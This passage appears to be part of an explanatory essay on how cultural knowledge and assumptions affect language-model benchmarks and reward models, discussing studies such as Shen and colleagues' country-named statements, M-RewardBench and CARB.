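American and Indonesian examples helped Qwen about as much as Arab ones, so most of its gain can't have come from facts about Arab life. Almheiri and colleagues suggest the cultures overlap, since seven of the 12 American examples didn't conflict with Arab values. A simpler explanation is that the examples taught the models how to answer this kind of question. Gemma started at 34.6%, about what guessing among three options would give. A second version of the task scored the probability a model gave to the right ending instead of asking it to choose an option.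 On that version, average changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 3.5.

The lack of a distance effect is also evidence against the transfer of facts. If the models were learning local customs, examples from a neighbouring country should have helped more than examples from far away. But on the multiple-choice questions, the average correlation between gain and distance was close to zero for all four models.

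ALLaM, which already did well, lost 15 points on average when its prompt included Arab examples. If the team had tested only Qwen with Arab examples, the examples would have seemed to supply knowledge the model lacked. The American and Indonesian examples serve as a control, as the sentence about black robes does, and they show why the experiment needs one.

### Universal facts in named countries

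Shen and colleagues reversed the problem by adding a country to statements that are true everywhere. For example, they asked whether it is true or false in India that water freezes into ice when cooled. They used the same 1,000 statements for China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States. In a separate task, they asked about customs that differ between countries, such as which side of a car the driver sits on. The table gives percentage accuracy in English.

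| Model and task | US | China | India | Iran | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, universal statements | 87 | 88 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| GPT-4, local customs | 81 | 85 | 81 | 44 | 53 |
| Llama 2 7B, universal statements | 43 | 26 | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| Llama 2 7B, local customs | 50 | 50 | 57 | 24 | 46 |

GPT-4 answered only 44% of the questions about Iranian customs correctly, but mentioning Iran did not affect its accuracy on the universal statements. Its errors were therefore specific to those customs rather than a general weakness on questions about Iran. Llama 2's accuracy on the universal statements, by contrast, fell by 11 to 17 points when another country replaced the United States, although the country had no bearing on the answer.

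The scores on universal statements are a crude measure because all the statements were true. Falcon 7B, another small model, scored 99% or 100% for every country, probably by answering "true" to nearly everything. A cautious model could also lose points for good reasons, as when Vicuna 13B rejected a general claim about parakeets because it might not hold for every species. Comparing countries within one model avoids most of this problem, since the statements stayed the same.

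Shen and colleagues also asked models to name the one country where a statement that applies everywhere was most likely to be true. Together, the models named the United States 6.8 times as often as Kenya. But the question was misleading, since the best reply was that the statement applied everywhere. The team discarded such replies, so the figure covers only those that named a single country.

### What a lower score means for each kind of question

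If a model's accuracy falls when only an incidental detail changes, as Llama 2's did with different country names, its performance is fragile. That is a fault in how it handles the question, regardless of what it knows about the country named. The tester still has to rule out errors introduced by the rewriting, such as a question in which curry is sold by the box.

When a question depends on needed knowledge, a lower score mostly shows ignorance, or a failure to recall, as with GPT-4 on Iranian customs.

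When a cultural assumption changes the answer, the model may not have made an error. If the story about Michael's empty plate names no country, a model that approves of what he did has answered as many people would.

Stating the rule would raise the score whether or not the story named Egypt, so a higher score alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or made a different but legitimate assumption. If the story names no country, adding the rule changes the question. The tester first has to check whether the original wording settled the answer, ideally by asking people from more than one place.

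### When the answer key trains the model

In the cases discussed so far, a doubtful answer key has only lowered a score, but developers also use judgements of this kind to train models. Preference data records which of two answers a person or a model rated higher. Developers train a reward model to predict these judgements, then use its scores to train a chatbot to give answers that score highly.

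*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 reward models in 23 languages other than English. The researchers used Google Translate to translate RewardBench, an English test in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers. People then removed items with several translation errors or with concepts specific to English, such as rhymes for "moon". The remaining items generally kept the original labels for which answer was better.

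Half of the items test reasoning. On these, the ten best reward models were on average 2.3 points less accurate in translation than in English, compared with 5.6 to 6.2 points on ordinary chat, harder chat and safety. GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better on the translated reasoning items than on the English ones.

The reasoning items are mathematics and programming problems, where only one of the two answers is correct. Much of a calculation or program also looks the same in any language. The small drop is therefore encouraging for judging solutions to maths problems in, say, Indonesian, but it is weak evidence about judging an argument over a family matter.

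Native speakers checked a sample in three languages. At first they agreed with the English labels on 84.1% of the Hindi items, 86.7% of the Indonesian items and 80.0% of the Spanish items. Agreement rose to between 94% and 98% after the team filtered the translations and discussed disagreements with the annotators. Most disagreements concerned safety, where an annotator had preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. The team classed these as annotation errors.

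Some of the disagreements were probably errors, since the safety items are meant to reward refusing harmful requests. Others are less clear. In one disputed Indonesian item, a user wants to make a remedy for anxiety from valerian root or kava, and one answer refuses while the other gives guidance. Views of home remedies may well depend on where someone lives. If the team treats a native speaker's dissent as a mistake, the final agreement can't show that the English standard holds elsewhere. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't examine cultural preferences.

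### Reward models that are good at mathematics

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test of those preferences that covers ten cultures. A reward model must pick the best of four answers on customs, values, safety or idioms. The team also used 17 reward models to train copies of the same chatbot. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the trained chatbots did on cultural tasks, while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%.

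Skill at judging mathematics didn't carry over to CARB. RRM-7B, a reward model that reasons before it decides, scored 79.9% on M-RewardBench but 40.9% on CARB, where guessing gives 25%. Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary chatbot used as a judge, scored 77.1% on M-RewardBench and 62.6% on CARB. Zhang and colleagues attribute results like RRM-7B's to training on preferences about mathematics and code.

RM-R1, another reasoning reward model, provides better evidence. The team retrained it on their own mixture of data, which included cultural preferences. Its CARB score rose from 54.6% to 75.5%, while its M-RewardBench score rose only from 77.8% to 79.2%. The method stayed the same while the examples changed, so missing knowledge probably explains much of the earlier weakness. Some of the gain may also have come from training data that resembled the test.

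Weaker reward models also responded to the wrong things. Their scores changed more when the team rephrased an answer, changed its language or removed the name of the culture than when the team altered the custom itself. For the best reward models, altering the custom changed the scores more than those other edits did.

CARB also contains outside assumptions. GPT-4o translated many of its prompts from English material. One source was the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website that also supplied the norms for *NormAd* and *CultureForest*. The site draws on interviews with people from the communities it describes, and experts check its entries, but it is meant to explain other cultures to Australians. Rao and colleagues note that it captures only the dominant customs of each country. If all three tests describe Egypt in similar ways, that may be because they share this source.

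### Whose judgement of a good argument

Researchers still use translated tests to choose judges. *M-Prometheus* (2025), a set of open multilingual judges, reports results on M-RewardBench, where GPT-4o scored 87.9% on reasoning in Arabic but 66.6% on the harder chat items. *CroCo* (2026) used the same test to vet the models that rank its training answers. Newer reward models beat the 2024 results, but a higher score still means closer agreement with labels that came from English.

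Using one standard for every language is reasonable for arithmetic and programs, because whether an answer is correct, such as Janet making $18, doesn't depend on culture. The case is much weaker for everyday arguments, where people can reason well and still prefer different conclusions, as the American and Hong Kong participants did when they had to justify their choice of product. A reward model trained on translated judgements from one of those groups would give the other group's reasons lower scores. A chatbot trained with that reward model would then learn to avoid those reasons, even when answering in the other group's language.

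Some preference tests start from local material. *mR3* (2025), which trains multilingual reward models, lists among its tests IndoPref, a set of 522 handwritten Indonesian prompts on subjects from mathematics to creative writing, with answers judged by human annotators. Using local judgements avoids importing English labels, but a test in one language can't show whether Indonesians and Americans differ over what makes an argument good. To find out, researchers would have to give the same pairs of arguments to people in several countries and keep each country's judgements separate.
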